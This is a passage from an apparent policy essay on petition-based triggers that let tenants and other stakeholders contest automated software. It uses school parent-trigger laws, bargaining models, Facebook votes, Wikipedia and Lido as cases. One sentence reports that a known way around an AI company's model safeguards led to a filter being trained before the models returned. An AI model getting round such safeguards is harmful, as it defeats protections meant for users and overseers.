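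The campaign's manager received $60,000 from Ed Reform Now, a New York non-profit organisation that the petition did not name. The appeal court found too little evidence that the organisation counted as a supporter. A disclosure rule for petitions about software should therefore require campaigners to name the original source of their money, or they could hide it by using an intermediary.

### What parents obtained

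Few schools reached the end of this process. Reid (2015), in *After Divisive Start, Use of 'Parent Trigger' Law Matures*, counted one school in the country, Desert Trails, that had become a charter under such a law, and six others in California that had used the law to secure changes. Six states had passed similar laws, but no school outside California had used one. In Columbus, Ohio, the law left the district to tell parents about their new power, and the head of a pro-charter group said parents heard little or nothing.

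The Hechinger Report, Reid and LAist's *How A Parent Revolt Sparked A Turnaround At This LAUSD School* describe several of the agreements that parents reached without a full takeover. The last agreement in the table came after Reid's count.

| School | What the parents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 24th Street Elementary, Los Angeles | 69% signed, and the board approved the petition | The district and a charter organisation share the school |
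| Weigand Elementary, Los Angeles | Campaigned for a new principal | The district replaced the principal |
| Lennox Middle School, near Los Angeles | Organised, but did not petition | A joint review of the school's needs and an improvement plan |
| West Athens Elementary, Los Angeles | Suspended their petition to negotiate | $300,000, mostly for extra staff |
| 20th Street Elementary, Los Angeles | Petitioned twice; the district rejected the second petition | A non-profit partner runs the school for the district |

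Education Week's *‘Parent Trigger’ Push Approved in L.A* (2013) reported eight letters of interest from organisations that wanted to run the 24th Street school. Unlike the parents at McKinley, those at 24th Street therefore had a real choice, and they used it to negotiate a partnership instead of a full conversion.

West Athens shows how bargaining can make up for a poor list of remedies. Parents there wanted less bullying and a safer school, and the agreement paid for an assistant principal, a part-time social worker and psychologist, and a safety officer. The statutory list included no such package. But when Reid visited in 2015, most parents at a meeting of the group said they were still dissatisfied, which surprised officials. The agreement apparently hadn't given the two sides a shared test of whether the school had become safer.

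At 20th Street, the parents of about three-fifths of the pupils signed the petition, but the district rejected it on legal technicalities in 2016. Parent Revolution thought the parents could win in court, but they did not want to wait two or three years. They accepted a compromise that kept the principal and most of the teachers, and added an assistant principal to help staff improve their teaching. The parents had bargaining power because they were threatening a takeover, but the prospect of a long lawsuit also helped the district.

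### What the test scores can show

In October 2014 Parent Revolution published science results for fifth-graders, aged about ten, at two of the schools. *Parent-Trigger Group Touts Student Academic Gains, Though Data Limited* (Reid, 2014) reported that the share scoring proficient or better rose from 21 to 65 percent at 24th Street in one year, and from 12 to 47 percent at Desert Trails.

These jumps are too large for random differences between children to explain, even if each year group had only 60 children. But results within a year group are not independent, because the children share two or three teachers, and one teacher who spends more time on science can raise the whole group's results. The figures also compare different children, since the fifth-graders of 2013 had moved on by 2014. At Desert Trails, about 170 of the new school's 552 pupils had not attended the old school the year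 before.

Researchers would need results from similar schools that weren't taken over, preferably over several years and in more than one subject, to separate the effect of the takeover from other causes. This evidence didn't exist because California had suspended most of its other tests that year while it introduced new ones. The results are encouraging but cannot show that the law caused the improvement. Parent Revolution partly conceded this when it called the data extremely limited.

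In a survey commissioned by the same group, 91 percent of parents at Desert Trails and 83 percent at 24th Street said their school had improved. The survey would have missed parents who disliked the change and had already moved their children elsewhere.

20th Street has better data. Between 2015 and 2018, its English and mathematics results were among the most improved in the Los Angeles district. John Rogers, an education researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, credits the new partner's work with teachers and points out that the school improved without the disruption the law was meant to cause. Seth Litt, a later head of Parent Revolution, replies that the district would not have brought in the partner without the petition. Both could be right, since Rogers is explaining how the school improved and Litt is explaining why the district acted.

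### Money and division

Parent Revolution paid for the campaign in Adelanto, including the lease on a five-bedroom house used as the campaign's headquarters. By 2014 the organisation had 33 staff and a budget of $4.5 million. Its funders included the Gates, Walton Family and Wasserman foundations. Opponents saw the law as a way for wealthy outsiders to privatise local schools. Austin called it patronising to assume that low-income parents could not think for themselves.

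Parents probably needed some outside help, because few can collect hundreds of signatures and then fight a school district in court. The greater danger, judging from McKinley, seems to be letting a campaign's funders also choose the remedy. The same foundations also fund some of the journalism about the law. Walton funds Education Week's coverage of parent empowerment, though the newspaper says it keeps editorial control, and Gates and Wasserman help fund The Hechinger Report.

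The campaigns also set parents against one another. In Adelanto, prosecutors charged two mothers, both leaders of the opposition, with felony vandalism of a classroom. Both pleaded not guilty. One of the campaign's former leaders accused Parent Revolution of encouraging parents to spread false information about teachers and opponents. Austin denied that his organisation had harassed anyone. The former leader liked the new school but seemed unsure whether it had been worth the fight. In 2013 he told Reid that he would do it again for the sake of the school's new director, but The Hechinger Report later wrote that he would not.

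Edwin Darden, of the social-justice organisation Appleseed, argued that the law started with confrontation instead of discussion, and proposed adding mediation. But the parents at Desert Trails had tried talking first. After losing the school, the district started a monthly council with parents and a free course on how the school system works, which nearly 400 parents completed. The campaign's leaders credited the law for changes like these. The district also had a financial reason to win parents over, because it lost state funding for each pupil who left for the charter school.

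### How the law fell out of use

In March 2017 California replaced both the Academic Performance Index and the federal progress measure with a new set of school ratings. The California Department of Education states in *Parent Empowerment* (2019) that it can no longer identify which schools the Act applies to. The department archived the programme in June 2019.

The legislature did not repeal the law, and an amendment to section 53302, which caps the number of schools subject to petitions at 75, took effect in January 2020. Litt told LAist that parents could still start a campaign, and criticised the state for not publishing a list of eligible schools. In the Palm Lane case, the district had argued that the law did not apply because the state had issued no progress report for 2014. The court disagreed, partly because the school had missed its targets in nine of the previous ten years. A school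 that began to fail after 2017 would have no such record under the old measures.

The housing association's quarterly figures on late repairs have the same weakness. If the association stopped publishing them or redefined a late repair, tenants could lose that route to a remedy without anyone voting to abolish it. The rule should keep the old measure in use until tenants agree to a new one.

### Where software differs

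A district cannot easily undo a school takeover. All 26 teachers at the new Desert Trails were new to the school, and the district had moved the former staff to other posts, so nobody could have restored the old school if parents had changed their minds after a year. The housing association can restore its old ranking much more easily if it has kept a working copy. California's threshold of half the parents is easier to justify for a change that is hard to reverse than for a month on the fallback, so it is a poor guide for most software.

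Software also changes faster than schools. In the 27 months between the Palm Lane petition and the appeal ruling, a provider might release a dozen updates, and the operator could claim that the version people complained about no longer existed. Under California's law, a school that qualified when parents submitted their petition generally stayed subject to it until the district decided, even if its results improved slightly. A petition about software could similarly apply to every later version until someone shows that the fault is gone.

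Checking for the fault would also be easier, because the association can test both versions of its software on the same repair requests. Parent Revolution had to compare one year's fifth-graders with the next year's.

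## What happens by default

California's law did not specify what should happen to a school during a long dispute, so the district could keep running Palm Lane while it appealed. A default outcome fills this kind of gap. It also affects what people agree to, because each side compares any offer with what it would get by refusing.

### Four points that need a default

A trigger can stall at four points: the petition misses its threshold, the operator doesn't answer in time, the two sides can't agree on a remedy, or a temporary pause runs out. At each point the software can keep running, the fallback can take over, or the software can stop with no fallback prepared. If the housing association's software stopped without a fallback, staff would have to read every request before sending a crew. The table shows what each default would do there.

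| Point | The system continues | The fallback runs | The system stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold missed | Tenants have to start again | Even a failed petition interrupts the service | Anyone can halt the software by starting a petition |
| No answer in time | The landlord can block a remedy by staying silent | The landlord loses its software until it answers | The landlord is under more pressure, but so are tenants who need repairs |
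| No agreement on a remedy | The landlord can refuse every proposal at no cost | Both sides can afford to keep talking | Whoever can least bear the disruption gives way |
| Pause expires | The landlord only has to wait | The landlord has to show that it has fixed the fault | A short pause becomes a permanent shutdown |

When a petition misses its threshold, the software should keep running, since the threshold would otherwise be pointless. But a landlord then benefits from using up the tenants' 90 days, for example by taking three weeks to confirm who counts as a household. Days when the tenants are waiting for the landlord should therefore not count toward the 90.

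A landlord that doesn't answer a successful petition gains from every day the software keeps running. The association's rule removes this advantage by bringing in the fallback after 30 days. The rule also has to define what counts as an answer, or the landlord could send a holding letter on day 29. It could require an answer to name the remedy, a completion date and the person responsible. A complete stop would put more pressure on the landlord, but it would harm a family without heating before it harmed the landlord.

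The default when a pause expires should depend on who ordered it. Under Mushkani's proposal for city services, an engineer can stop a system for four hours on incomplete evidence. Such a stop should lapse unless someone with more authority extends it, because otherwise one person's mistake could disrupt a service for weeks. After a successful petition, the fallback should stay in place until the landlord shows that the repair works. Any tenants who do better under the fallback would then have a reason to delay and could dispute every test, so the independent reviewer needs a deadline too.

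The software can also return in stages. Perez points out that Anthropic's two models did, with the worldwide return coming last, on 1 July 2026, after the company had trained a filter to block the known way around its safeguards. The association could first use the software only for the kinds of request it had ranked well, then add the others as it passed further tests.

### How a default affects an offer

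Disagreement over a remedy is the hardest of the four points, because the default influences what each side will propose. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model. It covers local referendums in which, for example, a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies. The superintendent, as "agenda setter", wants the largest budget that a majority will accept. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

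The same reasoning applies to the housing association. Suppose its software now ranks 90 percent of repair requests without human review, and the association would like 100 percent. The median tenant wants 40 percent, with half of the others wanting less and half wanting more. The association makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and tenants vote on it. Each tenant accepts the offer if it is at least as close to her ideal as what would happen if the offer were rejected.

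The association can work out its best offer in three steps:

1. It measures how far the default is from the median tenant's 40 percent.
2. It finds every share that is no further from 40 percent than that. The median tenant will accept any of these, and at least half of the tenants will vote with her if the offer is above the default.
3. It offers the highest share in this range.

If the default is a shutdown, the software ranks 0 percent of requests, which is 40 points below the median tenant's ideal. She would accept anything up to 80 percent, so the association offers 80. Suppose instead that the default is a fallback in which the simplest 30 percent of requests, such as dripping taps, join a queue by date without anyone reviewing them. This is only 10 points from her ideal, so the association can't get more than 50 percent.

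If the default is no change, the association keeps its 90 percent. Tenants would gladly accept a lower figure, but the association has no reason to propose one. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when the default is at or above the median voter's ideal, no higher proposal can win a majority, so the setter does best to keep the default.

The results differ if the tenants make the offer and the association can only accept or reject it. The association then accepts any share at least as high as the default. It would accept the tenants' 40 percent if the default is a shutdown or the fallback, but reject anything below 90 percent if the default is no change.

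| Default | Result if the association makes the offer | Result if the tenants make the offer |
|---|---|---|
| No change (90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Shutdown (0%) | 80% | 40% |
| Fallback (30%) | 50% | 40% |

A shutdown is therefore not always the best default for tenants. It hurts the association more than the tenants, since the association wants 100 percent, but an association that makes the only offer can still exploit the tenants' dislike of a shutdown. Even when the tenants make the offer, they do no better with a shutdown as the default than with the fallback.

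Tenants can end up worse off when the default is a shutdown than when it is no change. If the median tenant wanted 60 percent automation, she would accept 100 percent (40 points away) to avoid a shutdown (60 points away), so the association would move to full automation. With no change as the default, it would have stayed at 90 percent. A shutdown default works best for tenants who want almost no automation. If the median tenant wanted 10 percent, the association could get only 20 percent by threatening a shutdown, but it could keep 30 percent under the fallback.

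Romer and Rosenthal saw the same danger in a plan before the US Congress to review federal programmes every five years as if their budgets started at zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency that controls the budget proposal can make legislators choose between a generous budget and no programme at all. For important services, Romer and Rosenthal thought a default above zero would control spending better.

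Their article argues for a model without testing it, but suggests a test using school districts in Oregon whose fallback budgets depended on what each district had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts with low fallback budgets should now spend more than similar districts with high ones. They were still working on the test when they published.

Applying the model to the housing association reveals a gap in its rule. When a petition succeeds, the signatories choose the remedy, so the tenants make the offer. But when a single household relies on the quarterly figures, the association chooses the remedy. It matters most in this second case that the fallback is close to what tenants want.

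### What changes without the assumptions

Four of the model's assumptions are not quite true of a housing association: that the dispute is about one number, that people dislike too much automation exactly as much as too little, that there is only one offer, and that everyone's position is known.

If the dispute involves more than one issue, the two sides can trade. The association could keep its 90 percent but let staff review all damp complaints as part of the other 10 percent. Tenants with mouldy bedrooms might care far more about this than about the overall share, so a deal is possible even when the default is no change. But with several issues, there may be no median tenant whose vote decides the outcome, and for any given package, a majority may prefer some alternative.

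The median tenant's preferences may also be lopsided, but the fallback is still the better default for her. If slow repairs bother her more than impersonal ones, she might count each point below 40 percent as twice as bad as a point above it. She would then accept 100 percent to avoid a shutdown, but only up to 60 percent if the fallback were the default. If she instead counted each point above 40 percent as twice as bad, the association could get 60 percent with a shutdown as the default and 45 percent with the fallback.

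If offers are repeated, tenants can refuse the first and wait for a better one. They can wait longer under a tolerable fallback than during a shutdown, especially if their roofs leak. Romer and Rosenthal's first model left out repeated votes, but *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) covers sequences of elections and uncertain turnout.

If the association doesn't know what tenants want, it may propose too much. Suppose the default is a shutdown, or 0 percent, and the association proposes 80 percent, but the median tenant wants only 35 percent. The proposal is 45 points from her ideal and a shutdown is only 35, so tenants reject the proposal and the software is shut down, which neither side wanted. If the association thought her ideal was equally likely to be 35 or 40 percent, a proposal of 80 percent would have an even chance of failing, while 70 percent would pass in both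 cases. A careful association would therefore propose less than 80 percent. Uncertainty can get tenants a better offer, but it can also make the talks fail.

### Should a petition suspend the system during review?

When a petition arrives, nobody has yet checked whether it is right. If a faulty ranking keeps running during the review, the tenants it neglects continue to be neglected until the review ends. Replacing a sound ranking with the fallback leaves all the other tenants worse off during that time.

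Let p be the chance that a petition is justified. L is the daily harm that a faulty ranking does compared with the fallback, and C is the daily loss from running the fallback instead of a sound ranking. Suspension does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If one petition in four is justified, the association should suspend the ranking only if L is more than three times C. A good fallback reduces C, which makes suspension easier to justify.

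Irreversible harm makes L much larger. The association can fix a dripping tap after the review and compensate the tenant for the inconvenience, but a child with asthma who sleeps in a mouldy room for two more months may suffer lasting damage. If the association used its software to decide whom to evict, it should stop those evictions as soon as a petition succeeded, because a family that has lost its home may never get it back.

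A service that people need every day requires more caution. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but, as Perez notes, does not define the term. For repairs, it should at least mean that a crew still goes to a burst pipe within hours. For a formula that allocates home care, it could mean that everybody keeps the hours they had before the disputed cut. The state might then pay for some care that the review finds unnecessary, and might never recover the money. That seems a smaller harm than leaving someone without help to get out of bed.

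Staff could review damp complaints from the older blocks while the software handles everything else, so the association doesn't have to suspend the whole ranking. This would protect the people most at risk and leave the service almost unchanged for the rest.

Automatic suspension also makes a mistaken petition more damaging, just as pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. The association could require more signatures for a suspension than for a review. For example, 50 signatures could start a review, and 70 could also bring in the fallback. At the signing rates in the earlier example, the misleading leaflet would usually lead to a review but seldom to a suspension, while a ranking that did widespread harm would usually lead to both.

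The 25 badly harmed households would rarely reach either number. A separate rule would protect them better by letting the reviewer order a partial suspension when a few people face serious, irreversible harm.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook let its users vote on its governing documents three times, in April 2009, June 2012 and December 2012. Each time, turnout was too low to bind the company, and it adopted its own proposal.

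In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service without announcing it, and the new terms appeared to claim permanent rights over what people posted. According to EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, the company withdrew the change after 150,000 users formed a group against it. On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on its policies, but not on its product decisions.

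Under Facebook's draft rules, a proposed change went to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of all active registered users voted, and advisory otherwise.

Before the first vote, five computer scientists at Cambridge called the scheme "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They objected that Facebook would write the options, decide who counted as an active user and choose how prominently to advertise the ballot, and that it could repeat a proposal until users grew tired of voting. They also expected the 30 percent requirement to be unrealistically high.

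The first ballot asked users to choose between the new documents and the existing ones. openDemocracy's *E pluribus Facebook* reproduced its wording, which described the new documents as reflecting comments from users and experts and the existing terms as written entirely by Facebook. *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay 2009, Associated Press) reported that more than 600,000 people voted and nearly three-quarters supported the change. The company's general counsel said it would consider lowering the threshold for future votes, but it was still 30 percent three years later.

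In 2012 Facebook proposed a new data policy that users opposed. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reported 10,500 comments in English, and another 30,000 on the German page after a campaign by the group Europe v. Facebook. The company therefore had to hold a vote, which ran from 1 to 8 June. According to its statement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, about 297,883 of 342,632 votes were for keeping the existing documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

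In November the company proposed to end the votes. Schrage (2012), its vice-president for communications and public policy, argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that the 7,000-comment rule encouraged quantity over quality. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot, so it went to a vote. The ballot again offered only the proposed documents or the existing ones, so users could not accept the changes to the data policy without giving up the right to vote.

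| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | More than 900 million | More than 1 billion |
| Votes | More than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | About 0.3% | About 0.04% | About 0.07% |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | About 270 million | About 300 million |
| Result | 74% for the new documents | 87% for the existing documents | 88% for the existing documents |
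| What Facebook did | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents and ended the votes |

In both 2012 votes, most voters opposed the changes, but turnout fell short of the required 30 percent, so the decision defaulted to the company. This default became more important as Facebook grew. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that a larger user base made it easier to reach the fixed number of comments that triggered a vote, and harder to reach 30 percent turnout.

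The turnout rule also gave supporters of a change a reason not to vote. Ballots in favour also counted towards the 30 percent, so in 2012 a supporter helped the company most by not voting. A rule that counted only objections would remove this incentive.

Facebook and its users disagreed about why turnout was so low. Schrage wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), his statement on the last result, that the company had made substantial efforts to publicize the vote through emails and news feeds. Users quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* complained that the polls were hard to find and often didn't work.

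One of them argued that about 3,000 responses would be enough to represent the whole population. This is true of a random sample, but Facebook's voters had chosen to take part, and people who dislike a change are more likely to do so. The 88 percent therefore doesn't show that most users wanted to keep the old documents. The company could have found out by asking a few thousand randomly chosen users. A large platform could, by default, let a random sample decide when most voters reject a change but turnout is low.

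Comments did have some influence. Schrage wrote that feedback from users and talks with regulators led Facebook to clarify how it shared information with affiliated companies. But informal protests seem to have achieved more than the votes. EPIC recalled that Facebook had retreated from Beacon, a controversial marketing technique, in 2007 after 50,000 users signed a petition. In December 2012, nearly 590,000 votes did not stop the changes. The disputes differed in other ways, and by 2012 Facebook was a much larger, publicly traded company. Still, Facebook could conveniently answer critics by citing the turnout rule, as Bonneau and colleagues had feared when they wrote that the scheme might shield it from bad publicity.

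### The White House petition site

When the Obama administration opened a petition site, We the People, in September 2011, it promised only an official response to petitions that collected enough signatures within 30 days. The announced threshold was 5,000 signatures, but the administration raised it to 25,000 within weeks and to 100,000 in January 2013.

Replies could be slow, and nothing happened automatically if one never came, so petitioners could only wait or try to attract attention elsewhere. In August 2013, 30 successful petitions had been waiting an average of 240 days. By October 2016, the Obama administration had answered 321 of the 323 petitions that had reached their thresholds. The Trump administration took over the site in January 2017 and answered none until March 2018.

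The government also chose who answered the petitions. It gave those for legalising marijuana to the director of its drug control office, whom federal law required to oppose legalisation.

Sometimes the government's reply to a petition helped to change the law. In 2013 a petition asked the US government to let people unlock their mobile phones for use on another network. The White House supported the request, and Congress passed a law the following year. But the petition worked by persuading the White House and Congress, which were both free to refuse.

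The site's address began redirecting to the main White House website on the day President Biden took office in January 2021, and the petition service has not returned. A guaranteed reply could still be a useful default for petitions that narrowly fail. If 80 of the association's households signed, the association could owe them, in addition to the published count, a written answer within 30 days from someone who can change the ranking.

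## Community institutions, commercial operators and the option to leave

People have less need of a trigger if they can easily leave an operator or vote out its managers. A Facebook user who disliked the result of a vote could close her account, though she might lose touch with some friends, but an American whose White House petition got no reply had no other federal government to turn to. Operators differ in how easily people can leave them and whether people can vote out their managers, so the same rule may not suit them all.

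### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman about how firms, public services and other organisations recover when their quality declines. Customers who leave (exit) reduce an organisation's income, while those who complain (voice) tell it what has gone wrong. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and try to improve it first. Managers take complaints more seriously if they believe the people complaining will eventually leave.

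But easy exit can remove the people most likely to complain. In one of Hirschman's examples, the Nigerian railways' most dissatisfied customers, who would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. The railways could manage without their money because the state covered the losses.

The housing association could lose its critics in the same way. In the earlier example, an average of 80 of its 1,000 households sign a petition against a harmful ranking, so the petition almost always reaches the threshold of 50. Suppose cheap flats become available nearby, and half of the households that would have signed move out first. The newcomers don't sign because they have not yet had to wait for a repair. The petition then attracts 40 signatures on average, and its chance of reaching the threshold falls to about 7 percent. If only a quarter of the likely signatories left, it would still succeed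 about 92 percent of the time. The association could reduce the problem by letting former tenants sign for a year after they leave.

In a later article with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) decided that he had underrated voice. He had treated complaining as a burden that people are tempted to leave to others, but some people find it rewarding to campaign on a matter of public interest. He therefore expected customers to stop buying food that tastes worse, but to protest if it endangers their health. Tenants might likewise stop using a clumsy repairs app without complaining, but organise over mould in children's bedrooms.

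Complaints also carry more information than departures. Hirschman thought this especially useful when suppliers don't yet know how to provide a service well, as with day care for small children at the time. Many organisations that have just adopted AI are in this position.

Operators may not learn from departures that people are unhappy. Suppose three landlords use the same faulty software, and each loses 30 dissatisfied households a year to the other two. Each also gains 30, so none of them sees its income fall.

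Later research supports a link between competition and complaints. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) studied local telephone service and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture that people complain less when they have more alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models complaints as more likely in concentrated markets and tests the model on tweets to major American airlines. A lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction at a company with many rivals than at a monopoly, because unhappy customers may have left.

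### Exit and voice in AI systems

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, propose questions about exit and voice for anyone who deploys an AI system. On exit, they ask whether people can withdraw completely and without risk, whether competing systems exist, and what assurances people have about their data after they leave. On voice, they ask whether people have a clear and regular way to make proposals, and whether anyone considers the proposals and reports back.

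They want people to remain able both to leave and to object, because people deal with a system as consumers, who can go elsewhere, and as citizens, who have a right to dissent. Anyone should be able to leave, but enough people should choose to stay because they believe they can raise concerns. As the public comes to depend on social media platforms, leaving gets harder and raising concerns becomes more important.

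The paper's two examples are less convincing than its questions. An operator could preserve exit by letting vulnerable groups opt out of a public facial recognition system. But the camera may have to scan people's faces to find out whether they have opted out, so opting out could stop the system from using a match without preventing the scan. An operator could preserve voice by giving contractors a standard agreement to pass on to everyone whose data the system will use. That would inform people, but it wouldn't give them a way to change anything.

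Someone who walks past a camera isn't its customer, so they can't opt out by ceasing to use it. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that systems can harm people whom their designers never counted as users, and call for oversight and dissent strong enough to respond to hazards. They don't specify how many people must object or what the operator must then do.

### Community ties and real exit

A community institution may not listen to its members, and a company's customers may be unable to leave, though people often assume otherwise. So it helps to check separately whether an operator listens to its members or customers and whether they can leave.

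People have a real option to leave only if they can afford an alternative without the same fault and the system stops affecting them once they leave. A tenant who moves to another landlord that uses the same software has not escaped it. An institution's community ties are strong if the people affected can replace or overrule its managers soon enough to prevent further harm, not merely if it has a local address and a friendly newsletter.

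| | People can leave cheaply | People cannot leave cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong community ties** | A food cooperative whose members elect its board and can shop elsewhere | A county benefits office under an elected council |
| **Weak community ties** | A budgeting app with many rivals | A dominant online marketplace on which small traders depend |

The housing association is like the benefits office if tenants elect some of its board. Otherwise it is more like the marketplace, even though it is a non-profit. Moving house is expensive in either case.

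The same operator can also fall into different cells for different people. A customer of a food delivery app can switch to a rival in a minute, but a courier who switches might lose the good ratings that bring in work. A trigger designed for the typical customer could be useless to the courier, who needs it more because leaving is harder.

### Do commercial operators need a stronger trigger?

The argument for treating companies more strictly starts with their weaker ties to the people they serve. A tenant may run into the association's board members at the shops, but is unlikely to meet the investors who own a private landlord. A company also profits for as long as a money-saving system stays in use, and leaving may cost its customers more than putting up with the system. On this view, a petition against a company should need fewer signatures, set shorter deadlines and bring in the fallback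 sooner.

Companies can reply that they already fear losing customers. That fear can lead them to answer complaints when they have rivals, and sometimes even when they have few. Gans and colleagues treat complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, so a firm with market power may still answer them to keep those customers.

But the fear of losing customers doesn't help people who aren't customers. Workday sells its screening software to employers, not to job applicants. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can't switch to another vendor, and the employer may be satisfied with the software. The tenants are in the same position with the company that supplies the repair ranking.

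It is also unclear why public bodies should be treated more leniently. When Arkansas's formula cut a Medicaid recipient's home care, she could not apply to a rival agency. The state had no shareholders, but it also had a financial reason to keep the formula. Voters could remove the government, but few of them received home care. A rule that was strict only with companies would not have protected the recipients, who most needed it.

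Strong local ties can also work against minorities. If the ranking serves 975 households well and 25 badly, an elected board has an incentive to please the 975. Dobbe and colleagues cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that majorities need dissent in order to deliberate and experiment instead of simply imposing their decisions. But in a close community, a household that signs may face its neighbours' anger if the fallback would slow everyone's repairs. In such a case, the independent checker should keep signatories' names from other tenants too, not just from the landlord.

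Ownership is therefore a poor guide to how strong a trigger should be. If tenants of a private landlord and of the association sign at the same rates, fifty signatures are no better evidence of a fault at the landlord than at the association. How easily tenants can leave and how strong their community ties are make more useful guides, and they affect different parts of the rule.

The option to leave matters most for setting the petition threshold. If a petition wrongly fails, tenants are left with a bad ranking until they can move, which might take a month or two years. The longer that takes, the more false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a real fault. The threshold should therefore be lower for operators that people can't leave quickly, whoever owns them.

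An operator's ties to stakeholders matter most when setting deadlines and fallbacks. Members who elect a board can punish it for dragging out a review, so it may be safe to give that board longer to respond. An operator that answers only to investors should have less time and less control over the process, and if it misses a deadline, the fallback should start without its consent.

By this reasoning, the benefits office and the marketplace both need low thresholds, but the marketplace needs more outside control. The food cooperative can manage with a higher threshold and a slower procedure, as long as small groups have separate protection. Users of the budgeting app might benefit more from a right to take their records to a rival than from any petition.

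### When the operator rents its system

The association rents its software, so it can stop using the ranking but may not be able to inspect or change it. Tran calls the missing condition "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to require a response and correct the fault.

The association must also choose between exit and voice. Hirschman's first account focused on ordinary consumers, who can usually switch easily. In the later article he considered firms that buy a specialised product from one of a few possible suppliers. Such a firm often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one, so it has a stronger reason than a consumer to complain before it leaves. The supplier may have made a similar investment, which gives it a reason to listen.

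A landlord with 1,000 households may have invested far more in its relationship with the software provider than the provider has. If the provider has hundreds of other customers, losing this landlord would do it little harm. Landlords that rent the same software could negotiate together, much as tenants do when they sign a petition.

Hirschman also describes a merger between a firm and its supplier as a way to make voice routine. The equivalent for the association would be to build its own ranking and employ the people who maintain it. It could still depend on others, because, as Tran points out, an organisation can host a model locally and still rely on outside companies for chips, software tools and updates.

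The remedies differ in how much they need from the provider.

| Remedy | What the association can do alone | What it needs from the provider | Contract term that would secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Compare repair requests with completion dates | Logs, version history and access to the model | The reviewer may inspect all of these in confidence |
| Change to a factor or weight | Stop supplying an item of data | A corrected model | The provider makes and tests the change by a fixed date |
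| Return to an earlier version | Nothing, if the provider hosts the software | A working copy of that version | Notice of each update and a year's access to the version it replaces |
| Restriction to some requests | Send the other requests to staff | Usually nothing | No minimum volume of use |
| Switch-off | Run the fallback | The association's data in a usable format | Free export of data, and no fees while the fault lasts |

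Stopping the fees would give the provider a reason to act, since it would lose money during the delay. The contract could also give tenants the right to enforce these terms themselves, in case the association did not want to upset the provider. The provider would probably charge more for these terms, which is another reason for landlords to buy together.

Even under a good contract, the provider may be unable to make some changes. For example, it may rent a language model from a larger company and have no power to alter it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier research showing that developers who build on large technology companies' services and tools find it difficult to design values into their own products. The contract should therefore specify what happens if the provider can't make a change by the deadline. The simplest option is to let the association leave without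 a penalty.

Switching the system off at the association would also free only its own tenants from the ranking, not those of other landlords. Perez warns that AI agents act on other systems, so a stop at one point can leave activity running elsewhere. For example, switching off an agent would not cancel bookings it had already made with contractors.

### Stopping bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia relies on volunteer editors and on bots, programs that make edits automatically. Its rules require that editors be able to stop the bots. This resembles a stakeholder trigger with a very low threshold, because people who work alongside a system can interrupt it without first persuading its operator.

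A low threshold for stopping a bot brings back the unilateralist's curse, but on Wikipedia a false alarm usually does little damage. Human editors can continue while a bot is off, and the site keeps earlier versions of its pages, so people can reverse most of a bot's mistakes. If a benefits office gave every claimant a stop button, anyone who pressed it would interrupt other people's payments. The office could copy Wikipedia's rule only if its fallback were nearly as good as its software.

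Wikipedia's editors also have unusually strong ties to the people who run the bots, many of whom are volunteers too. An editor who stops a bot can discuss the fault with someone who knows the site's rules and has a reputation there to protect. A tenant who disagrees with a software company has no such ties to the people who run its system.

Wikipedia's editors have influenced its use of AI without any fixed threshold. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, paused its plans for AI-generated article summaries after editors objected. Their objections were closer to a successful protest than to a formal trigger, since the decision remained with the foundation. It had good reason to listen because it can't easily replace volunteers who leave. Readers who don't edit had little say, whether or not they wanted the summaries, though they would have seen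 them too.

### Delaying decisions at Lido

Lido has a much more precise rule. The service runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) whose currency is ether. Owners can "stake" ether, committing it to help secure the network in return for rewards. Lido pools deposits from owners and gives them a token, stETH, in exchange. But as *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* explains, holders of another token, LDO, vote on Lido's code and settings. They could approve a change that harms stETH holders, who can't vote on it.

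The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported that LDO holders had agreed to limit their own power. The vote closed on 30 June 2025. The current rule, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* and Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, works as follows:

1. After LDO holders approve a change, it waits at least three days.
2. stETH holders who object can deposit their tokens in a special account. If the deposits reach 1 percent of all stETH, decisions wait for 5 to 45 days, depending on the size of the opposition.
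3. If the deposits reach 10 percent, the "rage quit" stage follows that delay. No decision can take effect until the objectors' tokens have left Lido.

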